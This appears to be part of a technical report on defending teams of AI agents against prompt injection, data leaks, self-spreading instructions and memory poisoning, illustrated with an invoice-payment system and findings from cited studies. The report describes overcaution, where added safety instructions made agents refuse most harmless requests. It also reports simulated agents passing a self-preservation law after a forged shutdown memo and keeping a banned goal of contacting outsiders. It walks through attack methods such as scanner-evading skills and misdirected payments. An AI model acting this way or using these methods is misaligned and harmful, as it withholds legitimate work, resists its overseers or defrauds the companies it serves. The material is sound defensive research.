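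A company that develops software can hardly block GitHub, but it can approve its own repositories rather than the whole site. It also has to review its list of approved sites, because a site's owner can change. The combination of permissions that an attacker needs is common. The security company Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and agent skills (instruction files that an agent loads when needed). Help Net Security reports that half of the servers that could send data outside could also read untrusted text and sensitive data.

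Some attackers directly instruct agents to leak data. Another security company, Ox, collected suspicious components from public sources in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 44% of the agent skills in this collection contained instructions to send data out. The figure covers only components Ox already considered suspicious, so it is not the rate among skills in general.

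Suppose the reader in the invoice system is allowed to answer suppliers who ask about an invoice. The attacker, who sent an invoice, is then an approved recipient, and a compromised reader could send them other suppliers' prices from the same mailbox. A list of approved recipients would not prevent this. The company has to restrict what the reader can see, for instance by letting it open only the conversation it is answering, or restrict what a reply can contain.

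Fixed replies make the second restriction measurable. If the reader must choose one of eight standard replies, each reply can convey at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. An 18-digit bank account number contains about 60 bits, so leaking it would take at least 20 replies, unless the reader also signals information through the timing of its replies. A single free-text reply could contain the whole number. The drawback is that suppliers with unusual questions would have to wait for a person to answer.

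### Using up a shared budget

A compromised agent can also stop the others from working by using up a resource they all need. Agents often share a budget of tokens, the units in which providers measure model use. The reader can exhaust this budget without exceeding its own share, because the recipients of its messages also use tokens to process them.

Suppose the company allows ten million tokens a day for all four agents. The reader writes a report of 20,000 tokens, full of irrelevant detail. The reviewer takes ten steps to assess it, and its model processes the whole report at each step, using 200,000 tokens in total. After 50 such reports, the reviewer has used the entire daily budget, while the reader has written only one million tokens. An individual limit on the reader would have to be very low to prevent this. The runtime could instead count the tokens other agents use because of the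 reader's messages as the reader's own usage, and reserve part of the budget for each of the other agents.

There is little direct evidence from teams of agents. In the closest parallel, researchers deliberately leaked a key to OpenAI's models on Chinese forums and chat groups. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) reports that strangers used 100 million tokens with it. These users were not compromised agents, but the case shows how much can be consumed with a single valid credential when nothing limits its use. Large messages can exhaust memory as well as money. Akamai notes that MCP sets no limit on message size, so the operator has to set one.

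Agents also share the attention of the people who review their requests, and a compromised agent can use it up. If every change to a record needs a person's approval, as AppOmni recommends, the agent can submit hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. The reviewer may start approving requests without reading them, or fall so far behind that legitimate work stops. Human approval is therefore most useful when it is reserved for a few important actions and the number of requests each agent can make is limited.

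### Permissions that shrink with each delegation

The principle of least privilege gives each agent only the permissions its job requires. The reader agent needs the invoice mailbox, but not the supplier register, a command line or the power to create agents. This limits all the misuse described so far, since an attacker can misuse only what the reader agent holds or can persuade others to use. However, someone has to work out each job's permissions and revise them when the job changes. An operator who finds this tedious may grant broad access to keep the system working.

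Delegation can undo the principle if each agent passes on everything it has. A safer rule lets permissions only shrink along the chain. Let $P_{i-1}$ be the permissions of the agent that delegates a task, $D_i$ the permissions it chooses to hand over, and $L_i$ the most that the receiving agent may ever hold. For this task the receiving agent then has

$$P_i = P_{i-1} \cap D_i \cap L_i.$$

The result contains only what all three sets share, so it can never be larger than $P_{i-1}$. For example, suppose the coordinator can read every purchase order. It gives the reviewer only the order for invoice 731, and the reviewer gives a helper agent only that order's price list. An attacker who takes over the helper can read only that price list.

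This rule alone would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack. The chain began with an administrator who could read every ticket, so if each agent passed on all its permissions, every agent in the chain could read every ticket too. Limiting $D_i$ to the ticket under discussion would have stopped the attack. So would a stricter rule under which permissions also depend on who wrote the text the agents are acting on. The attacker could not read the confidential ticket, so agents acting on the attacker's text could not have read it either.

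The stricter rule treats the confused deputy as a problem of untrusted information influencing a trusted action, a connection that Rajani, Garg and Rezk formalize in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Applied literally, though, the rule would stop the invoice system from working. Suppliers are not allowed to read the company's purchase orders or move its money, so no agent acting on a supplier's invoice could do either. The company needs an exception, such as letting the reviewer compare an invoice with its order and return only "approved" or "rejected", and attackers will then focus on that exception.

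### Approval tokens and policy checks

An approval can also be limited to one action. When the reviewer approves invoice 731, the runtime can issue a token that lists the action, the invoice, the amount, the account, an expiry time and a random number that it will never use again. It then signs the token. Before sending money, the payment tool does the following:

1. It checks the signature and the expiry time.
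2. It compares the invoice, amount and account in the token with those in the payer's request.
3. It looks up the random number, rejects the token if the number is already on its list, and otherwise adds it.
4. It asks a policy check whether the company's rules allow this payment.

The third step has to be an indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the number could appear unused for both, and the supplier would receive the money twice.

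The token shows that the reviewer approved this exact payment, while the policy check determines whether the payment is allowed, regardless of who approved it. The policy check is ordinary software that compares the proposed action with written rules, so instructions or arguments in an invoice have no effect on it. The check works only if the payer cannot reach the bank by another route.

Safin and colleagues cite two designs with similar restrictions. AgentBound confines tool servers to predefined capabilities, and Signed-Prompt accepts privileged commands only with a signature. Their own study better shows which protection is effective, because they switched tokens and policy checks on and off separately.

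### The experiment with a captured reviewer

Safin and colleagues used the four-agent system described earlier, in which a Researcher gathers information, a Validator reviews the task, an Executor acts, and a Supervisor calls the other three in a fixed order. The Supervisor was ordinary code, and the Researcher and Validator ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The Executor could change a database of 1,000 email headers from the collapsed energy company Enron, so the researchers could measure what happened rather than what an agent said it would do.

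The 60 tasks covered 13 types of action. Each task was run with three random seeds, giving 108 trials of legitimate tasks and 72 of unsafe ones in each condition. With authorisation on, the Executor required both a single-use token for the task and approval from the policy check.

| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks that got past the review |
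|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured Validator | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Captured Validator | Authorisation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Planted approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Planted approval in a document | Authorisation | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Planted approval in a document | Authorisation and filter | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The last column distinguishes a failed review from actual harm. When the Validator was captured, every unsafe task passed review, whether or not authorisation was on. But authorisation stopped the Executor from acting on the Validator's approvals.

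The protection came from the policy check, since tokens alone had no effect against an attacker who held the signing secret. Tokens are still useful against an attacker without the secret, who could not forge one or reuse an old one, but the experiment did not test that weaker attacker.

The fall from 100% to 0% is less impressive than it sounds because the 100% follows from the design, as noted earlier, and the 0% nearly does too. In the main experiment, the policy was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so any program that enforced it correctly would stop every unsafe task.

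Safin and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test with a second policy, a list of which actions are allowed on which resources. That policy did not have access to the labels, and it also stopped every unsafe action. But the same group wrote both the policy and the tasks, and the policy agreed with the labels on all 60. A real company will have many more kinds of action, and its rules will sometimes be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a check outside the models can contain a captured reviewer, but it provides little evidence about how hard it is to write the right rules.

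It also covers only one model, one framework and one arrangement of agents, and the separate test of tokens and policy used a single seed.

### Filtering out false approvals

The planted approvals did their damage by making the Validator block legitimate tasks. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably due to chance, since the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 28.1% to 70.0%. Authorisation did not cause the fall, because it can only stop tasks and never releases one that the Validator has blocked.

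Safin and colleagues therefore added a filter called the Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, with instructions to find and delete claims that someone has already approved the task or that no further oversight is necessary. It leaves the rest of the summary alone and cannot approve or block anything.

The filter removed the planted claim in 97.2% of trials, and the share of legitimate tasks that the Validator blocked fell from 49.1% (53 trials) to 7.4% (8 trials). In a separate comparison of all 60 tasks with and without the planted claim, the filter caught every claim and deleted nothing from the clean versions.

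However, the Validator also approved unsafe tasks in 3 of 72 trials (4.2%), up from none before. Safin and colleagues suggest that the obvious forgery had led the Validator to reject almost everything suspicious, and that without it the Validator had to judge the tasks by their content and sometimes got them wrong. The policy check stopped all three tasks. Without that check, the Executor would have carried them out, so adding the filter to a system that has no policy check could make it less safe.

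The near-perfect detection rate should not be expected elsewhere, because the planted text openly claimed approval. An attacker who knew about the filter could write something subtler, such as that the supplier's prices match last year's. The filter still suits the invoice system quite well. Genuine approvals there arrive in messages from the reviewer, so deleting claims of approval from the reader's reports would rarely remove anything the company needs.

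### A permitted payment to the wrong account

A policy check can enforce only rules about facts available to it. Suppose the company's policy allows a payment if the reviewer has approved it, the supplier has an open order, the account matches the supplier register, and the amount is at most €20,000.

The attacker owns Halden Print, a small firm that supplies the company and has an open order with no fixed price. Halden Paper, an unrelated supplier, sends an invoice for €1,800. The compromised reader reports it as an invoice from Halden Print.

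| Rule | Result | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has approved the payment | Passes | The reviewer saw only the reader's report |
| The supplier has an open order | Passes | The invoice belongs to another supplier's order |
| The account matches the register | Passes | It is the correct account for the wrong firm |
| The amount is at most €20,000 | Passes | The limit does not show who should receive the money |

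The approval token does not help either, because it ensures that the payer sends exactly €1,800 to the account the reviewer approved, which is the attacker's. The payment also passes the check against the supplier's account on file, which would catch an invented account number.

The company can stop this version by having the policy check the email address that sent the invoice, which comes from the runtime rather than the reader, and require that it belong to the supplier being paid. The attacker could then send a real invoice from Halden Print and have the reader add a false delivery surcharge to its report. If the policy allows surcharges of up to 10%, the payment still passes the check.

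That rule does limit the loss. If Halden Print's orders come to €40,000 a month, false surcharges can cost the company at most €4,000 a month, as long as the policy adds up all payments on an order instead of checking each one alone. Without the running total, the attacker could split a large theft into many small payments. Lowering the allowance to 2% would reduce the maximum to €800 a month, but a person would have to check more of the genuine surcharges.

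## How does harmful content travel from agent to agent?

The false surcharge costs the company money only while the attacker controls the reader. But a sentence that other agents repeat can reach agents the reader never writes to, and it can stay in use after the operator repairs the reader.

### One sentence in five steps

Suppose the owner of Halden Print hides a line in an invoice to claim that the company has exempted Halden Print from purchase orders, and to ask whoever reads it to tell their colleagues.

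| Step | What happens | Source named in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The reader opens the emailed invoice | An outside email |
| Summarised | The reader tells the coordinator about the exemption | The reader |
| Forwarded | The coordinator mentions the exemption when it assigns the invoice to the reviewer | The coordinator |
| Stored | The reviewer saves the exemption in shared memory as a note on the supplier | The reviewer |
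| Read again | Three weeks later, the reviewer opens the note while checking another invoice | The reviewer |

Every name in the last column is correct, but only the first frame points outside the company, and only the reader agent saw it. By the last step, the reviewer finds what looks like its own earlier conclusion. The coordinator and the reviewer are both honest, yet each has stated the attacker's claim under its own name.

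Harmful content becomes harder to trace when agents summarise it. The agent reading an invoice might write "the invoice states that Halden Print is exempt", which the coordinator shortens to "Halden Print is exempt". The runtime can keep the original frame attached when an agent forwards a message unchanged, but a summary is new text, and its true sender is the agent that wrote it. Taint labels, which follow untrusted data through every later step, are meant to solve this problem. Microsoft Research describes the same problem in networks of agents, where information can pass through a chain of unaware agents until none of them can tell where an attack began.

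The line in the invoice can spread in three ways. First, it asks agents to inform their colleagues, which works only on agents that obey it. Second, agents that believe its claim about the exemption repeat it without being asked, as they do with other useful facts. Third, it can spread through a stored note, which has no effect until an agent opens it, possibly long after the attacker has gone.

### Instructions that ask to be repeated

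In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) designed a text that spreads through a team of agents like a computer virus. It instructs each agent to drop its task and repeat the whole text to the next agent, and it assigns jobs according to the agents' tools. It also carries a note where agents add what they find. In the data-theft version, a web reader picks up the text, a database agent adds private records to the note, and a coding agent sends them to the attacker. The theft needs all three because the database agent can read the records but cannot send them out.

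They tested teams of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o agents on scams, malicious links and manipulated content, using 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. They compared the self-repeating text with a simpler one that asked the first agent to pass on a single command. When all agents could see every message, the self-repeating text was 13.92% more successful than the simpler one on GPT-4o and 209% more successful on GPT-3.5. In data theft with more than three agents, however, the simpler text did better, probably because each agent could make mistakes when copying the long text.

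When agents saw only messages from their predecessors, the self-repeating text was about 20% less successful, but the simpler text rarely got past the second agent. The invoice system is closer to this case, since the payer does not see what the reader writes. An instruction from the invoice would reach the payer only if every agent on the way repeated it.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one compromised agent at the start. In the smallest town, the compromise spread to all ten agents in 4.7 turns on average. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so reaching all ten takes at least four turns.

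An instruction can also spread without being copied exactly. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents, including a coordinator and an agent that operated a robot. They sent one of the other five an order that would destroy the laboratory if the robot carried it out. Without any defence, this happened in 23.3% of runs, averaged over five OpenAI models from 2024. The researchers had written 12 versions of the order, but the agents reworded it as they passed it on, so many more versions circulated. A filter that recognised only the original 12 would have missed the new versions.

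Both studies used older models, and current ones may ignore such crude text. The closest recent test is *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw reads a set of instruction files at the start of each session. The attack gets an agent to add the attacker's text to one of these files, act on it after a restart, and send it to other agents in shared chats.

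A trial counted as a success only if all three stages worked. That happened in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates may not apply to their models. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the text travelled from agent to agent, up to a maximum of five hops:

| How the text travelled | Success in all three stages | Average number of hops | Success per hop |
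|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Recommended skill | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Instructions in a message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

Agents share a link or a skill by passing on a pointer to the same file, so the text stays the same. A model rewrites instructions in a message at every hop, which hides where they came from but also makes them less forceful. For example, a coordinator's directive became a colleague's suggestion.

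A second framework, Hermes Agent, scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original harmful commands in every attempt. After Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack, every skill passed the scanner and 57% of trials succeeded, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw with the same model. The researchers expect the attack to spread more slowly outside the laboratory, because real channels are busier and people may notice an odd request to change an agent's settings.

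### False facts

Unlike a malicious instruction, a false fact contains no command that could be lost when agents rewrite it. In 2026 the American company Emergence AI published an experiment that shows how agents handle false news. The company simulated eight towns with ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents earned money, voted on laws and kept memories. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, but the Grok 4.3 town ended on the fourth day after all its agents ran out of energy.

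On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, with the false news that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. The agents in every town began to act without checking whether this was true. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its legacy. Over the next five days, it adopted several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank.

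Some agents in the DeepSeek town checked the news and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to publish their correction. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' experiments, in which agents rarely dropped false claims.

Reliable message framing would have exposed the forged memo, but it could not have stopped agents from repeating the news in their own names.

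Corrections also have to cover everything agents have based on the false claim. If the reviewer deletes the note about Halden Print's exemption, the invoices it approved because of that note stay approved.

### Content that waits in memory

Between the fourth and seventh days of the same experiment, the researchers sent the agents links to a malicious page, and later messages with malicious instructions in the text itself. Some of the messages appeared to come from another resident. In all seven surviving towns, agents recognised the threat and warned others. But some kept interacting with the content, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information.

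One agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science points out that someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over. This was a single incident in an environment built to expose weaknesses, so it does not show how often this happens. Each model had only one town, so the differences between towns may also be due to chance.

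How easily harmful text gets into memory seems to depend on the system. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reports that outside text rarely led the agents to overwrite their own memory files. This finding comes from early attempts, since the main experiments started with the harmful text already in place. In the AgentWorm trials, the attacker's text got into the instruction file 64% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Those trials used different models from *Bad Memory*, and the attacking agent could keep trying for up to three conversations of eight turns each.

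In their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues planted harmful rules in the files of a fictional software engineer. They then gave the agent an ordinary task that would reveal whether it followed the rule. In some runs, they next gave it an unrelated task, during which it might rewrite its memory, and then tested it again. Planted rules could affect both the current session and later ones, though how often they did varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

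It also matters which file the text is in. An agent loads some files at the start of every session, so text in them reaches the model every time, while it opens other files only if they seem relevant. In one test on OpenClaw, the planted text was still in an automatically loaded file after five restarts in all 90 trials, and the agents acted on it after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived.

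Harmful text can also get into memory without changing any instruction file. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) describes links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, so one click can plant a memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint. A document contains hidden text recommending a company for urgent travel changes, and an assistant stores this in memory as a fact about how the organisation handles travel. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company. A filter that looks for commands could easily miss this text, because it only needs to look like a fact.

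Shared memory can carry an attack from one user to another. A Princeton University blog describes an attack on Eliza, an agent that can send cryptocurrency. One user gets Eliza to store a false payment rule, and days later Eliza follows it while making a payment for another user, who never sees the attacker's message. In the invoice system, a note saved while handling one supplier could affect payments to another.

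A compromised agent can otherwise work normally, which makes the compromise hard to notice. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes agents that serve their users as usual while keeping harmful instructions for a later, unrelated session.

Memory can preserve unwanted goals even without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses agents that store goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When researchers turned off the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead. The Claude agents in Emergence AI's experiment decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that this goal persisted through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions.

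### When content keeps spreading

A simple model shows when content dies out and when it can keep going. Suppose each affected agent reaches $c$ other agents, and each of those adopts the content and passes it on with probability $p$. On average, one affected agent then affects

$$R = cp$$

others. With $c=4$ and $p=0.3$, $R$ is 1.2, so each round of agents is on average 20% larger than the last. With $c=2$, $R$ is 0.6 and the rounds shrink. The expected total, including the first agent, is then

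$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} = \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5.$$

An $R$ above 1 does not guarantee a large outbreak, because the first few agents may happen to ignore the content. Let $q$ be the probability that the spread from one agent eventually stops. For each of its four contacts, either the contact ignores the content, with probability 0.7, or it adopts it and the spread from there stops too, with probability $0.3q$. So

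$$q = (0.7 + 0.3q)^4,$$

and the smallest solution is about 0.60. Even with $R=1.2$, the content dies out 60% of the time. But an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 79% chance that at least one of them keeps spreading.

The model assumes that affected agents always reach new agents. This is roughly true at first in a large network, but the invoice system has only four agents, so any spread there ends quickly. The content can still reach the payer even if $R$ is far below 1, as false reports can in a one-way pipeline.

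It also assumes that agents adopt the content independently. Agents that run on the same model may all fall for the same text. In the extreme case, a text with $p=0.3$ would fool every agent 30% of the time and otherwise fool none. The average is the same as before, but a text that fools one agent would reach the whole network.

The probability $p$ also changes as content spreads. Rewriting can lower it, as in the AgentWorm chains, while repeated attempts raise it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts.

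Memory raises $R$ by giving an affected agent more time to pass the content on. Suppose an agent reaches two new agents in each session and $p$ is 0.3. If it forgets the content after one session, $R$ is 0.6. If it remembers the content for three sessions, it reaches six agents and $R$ is 1.8. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, where agents recalled only their three highest-ranked memories, a text died out after about three turns if it had no trick to raise its ranking. The trick raised GPT-4o's rating of the text's importance from 1.94 to 10 out of 10, and the text spread through the whole town.

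Harmful content that would die out within one type of agent can spread when different types interact. Suppose a network contains readers and reviewers, and each affected agent affects an average of 0.6 agents of its own type and 0.5 of the other. The content would die out among readers alone or reviewers alone, but in the mixed network $R$ is 1.1, so it spreads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a similar example in which mixing two groups raises the growth factor to 1.092, and limits on outside contact and memory lower it to 0.381. The paper reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of dormant planted content leading to destruction across many systems, although researchers had demonstrated the separate steps.

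Cautious agents lower $R$. If a share $s$ of agents always refuses, $R$ becomes $cp(1-s)$, so an $R$ of 1.2 would fall below 1 once more than a sixth of the agents refuse. Microsoft Research saw early signs of this in its tests, where a small fraction of agents adopted protective habits that limited how far attacks spread.

Zhang and colleagues estimate $R$ at between 2.0 and 4.2 for OpenClaw, depending on the model. They multiplied measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent, so $R$ could be much lower in a sparser network. But they counted only agents that both passed the text on and carried out the harmful command, which makes the estimates too low, because an agent whose tools block the command can still infect others. With Kimi-K2.5, 40% of trials succeeded in full, but the agent passed the text on in 55%, and using that rate raises its $R$ from 2.0 to 2.75.

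Cleaning agents one by one may not be enough either, because a cleaned agent can pick up the same text again. In a projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents where operators clean half of all infected agents in every round of contacts, about 37% of the agents remain infected. That is the result even if every agent runs on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models.

### Warning the agents

An operator can try to lower $p$ by changing what the agents read. The simplest change is to put the sending agent's name in front of each message. Lee and Tiwari tried this, and it reduced attack success by only 5%. They used a plain-text label and models that are now old, but the result is unsurprising because the agents still had to decide what to do with a correctly labelled message.

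The label helped much more in combination with other measures. One was to insert a special symbol into text from other agents to distinguish it from the user's. The symbol alone stopped every attack at first, but after Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack, 76% succeeded. The symbol and the label together stopped all of them. Combining the label with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3% of attacks through. These figures come from attacks written by hand, and an attacker who adapts to the combination may do better. Gadgil and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

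Warnings can also make agents reject legitimate requests. Peigné and colleagues compared two kinds of defence in their simulated laboratory. One added a safety instruction to every agent. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each defence had an active version in which agents also warned others. The researchers separately tested whether agents would still follow unusual but harmless requests.

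| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted | Harmless requests accepted by GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 91.7% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | 26.1% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 92.2% |

On GPT-4o, the instructions stopped every attack, but the agents then refused most of the harmless requests. A reviewer that suspicious would be little use to the invoice company whenever a procedure really changed. The vaccines gave similar protection without making agents refuse most harmless requests, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But willingness to follow odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and most of the differences in protection between the four defences are small enough to be due to chance. On GPT-3.5,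 both kinds of instruction made the attack more likely to succeed. Vaccines and poisoned memories both work because agents trust what they find in memory.

Zhang and colleagues tested warnings of the kind OpenClaw users write for their own agents, on four of the five models. The attack succeeded 65% of the time without warnings, 55% with general advice to be careful, 53% with a rule to treat outside content as data rather than instructions, and 37% with an explicit ban on changing the agent's own instruction files. The attacker's text often ended up in the same file as the warning, where the model gave both equal weight and followed whichever was more specific about what to do next.

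OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which discards changes to those files after each session, stopped the attack completely. With the strongest warning alone and five contacts per agent, $R$ would still be at least 1.85. To bring $R$ below 1 at that success rate, the operator would have to limit each agent to at most two contacts.

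## How far can isolation stop harmful content?

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the self-spreading text by discarding it before the next session could read it. Isolating information in this way controls what a model reads, while the permission tokens and policy checks described earlier control only what it can do afterwards. Strict spending limits don't stop a payer from reading that Halden Print is exempt from purchase orders, treating it as true and repeating it, but good isolation keeps the claim from reaching the payer.

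### Separate contexts, memories and routes

The operator can start a fresh reviewer for every invoice, so that a hidden line in invoice 731 is no longer in the context when the model assesses invoice 732. But the reviewer also loses useful information from earlier invoices, so it can't tell when a supplier has just sent the same bill twice.

If the reviewer saves such things in memory, the memory needs dividing too. The company could keep separate notes for each supplier and show the reviewer only the notes on the supplier it is dealing with. A false note from Halden Print would then affect only payments to Halden Print, but that is still what the attacker wants. The company needs a stricter arrangement for exemptions, such as a list that only employees can change. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that divided memory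 and separate privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts.

The operator can also remove routes between agents. If the reader can write only to the reviewer, its text cannot reach the coordinator or the payer directly. This lowers the number of contacts in the spread model, but the reviewer can still repeat what it reads.

Finally, the operator can take all tools away from the agent that reads untrusted text. The runtime fetches the email, gives it to that agent and collects the answer. The agent has no mailbox, no memory and no way to contact other agents. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text and a privileged model that never sees the text plans and calls tools. An attacker who takes over the quarantined model controls only its answer, so the remaining risk depends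 on what that answer can contain.

### A report with three fields

Suppose the reader can no longer write free text. For each invoice, it returns a supplier number, an amount and one of eight status codes: ordinary invoice, credit note, reminder, delivery surcharge, changed bank details, fraud warning, unreadable, or needs a person.

The status field, like the eight standard replies described earlier, carries at most three bits, so it cannot hold an instruction. With 500 suppliers, the supplier number carries about 9 bits, and an amount of up to €20,000 in whole cents carries about 21. The whole report therefore carries at most 33 bits, roughly as much as four typed characters, so the reader cannot fit a sentence about purchase orders into it. The reader could spread a longer text over many reports, but an honest reviewer would treat the amounts only as amounts and would not decode the text.

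Ordinary software has to enforce the format by rejecting unknown supplier numbers, impossible amounts and unrecognized status codes. It must not quote the rejected text in an error message to another agent, because that would deliver the text anyway. Harmful text could also reach the reviewer when software looks up a supplier number and shows the supplier's name. If suppliers type their own names when they register, one could include an instruction in its name.

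A compromised reader can no longer persuade the reviewer with an argument, but it can still enter false information in the fields. For example, it can give a wrong amount or choose "ordinary invoice" when the supplier's email contains a fraud warning.

The format also loses legitimate information. If a supplier writes that half the delivery arrived damaged and offers a discount, the only suitable code is "needs a person". If one in ten invoices needed that code, a company that receives 200 invoices a day would need someone to read 20 emails. Restricted formats suit routine work much better than negotiation or research, where unexpected details are often the reason for reading a document.

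### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the dual-LLM pattern to more varied tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe its parts. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay invoice 731 if it matches the purchase order.

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short Python program that fetches the invoice and the order, compares them, and then either pays or alerts the clerk.
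2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the invoice in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the invoice to a quarantined model, which returns the amount in a fixed structure.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from that value inherits the tags.
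5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might, for example, forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

If the invoice contains an instruction to email the company's price list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the planning model cannot add one after the interpreter opens the invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

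The invoice can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the quarantined model returns a false amount that matches the order, the program pays. This is called branch steering, and it matters more when the program has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Fake cookie banners could steer these agents, and it was hard for the paper's checks to tell them from real banners without disrupting legitimate tasks.

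*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model.

The loss may be greater than seven percentage points for a company like the one in the example. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking suite. Without those checks, the plan is still fixed, but an attacker can change the data that goes into a planned payment.

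CaMeL also fails on tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents. If the clerk asks the agent to do whatever a supplier asks for in an email, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email. The planning model needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so someone has to document every tool.

### Leaks through steps a program skips

The interpreter can also fail to track where information came from. Garby and colleagues show this with a secret bank balance. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the second step. CaMeL changes a variable's tag only in steps that run, so the mark is still tagged as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then email the mark to an attacker without violating the policy.

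CaMeL's retry loop created another leak. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. Because the loop ran outside the part of the system that tracked information, an attacker could repeat the attempts until the whole secret had leaked.

These are faults in one implementation, but they are easy to make. Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used a proof checker to verify that its rules prevent such leaks. The proof doesn't cover the small amount of information that can leak through whether a program finishes. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and attacks on the agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

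### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planning model chooses one step at a time, so it does not need a complete plan in advance. The runtime tracks what the model has read.

Every piece of data has two labels. Its integrity label is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and its confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it combines their labels:

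$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

For integrity, combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result ($T \sqcup U = U$), so a report based on a trusted purchase order and an untrusted emailed invoice is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

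When a tool returns an email, FIDES labels each field separately. The sender's address may be trusted while the body is not. If a field would lower the integrity of the planning model's context, FIDES puts the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to a tool unopened, for example to forward an email.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, with the answer going into another variable.
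- It can open the variable and read the text, which makes its whole context untrusted.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. Operators can require both rules or only one, depending on the tool.

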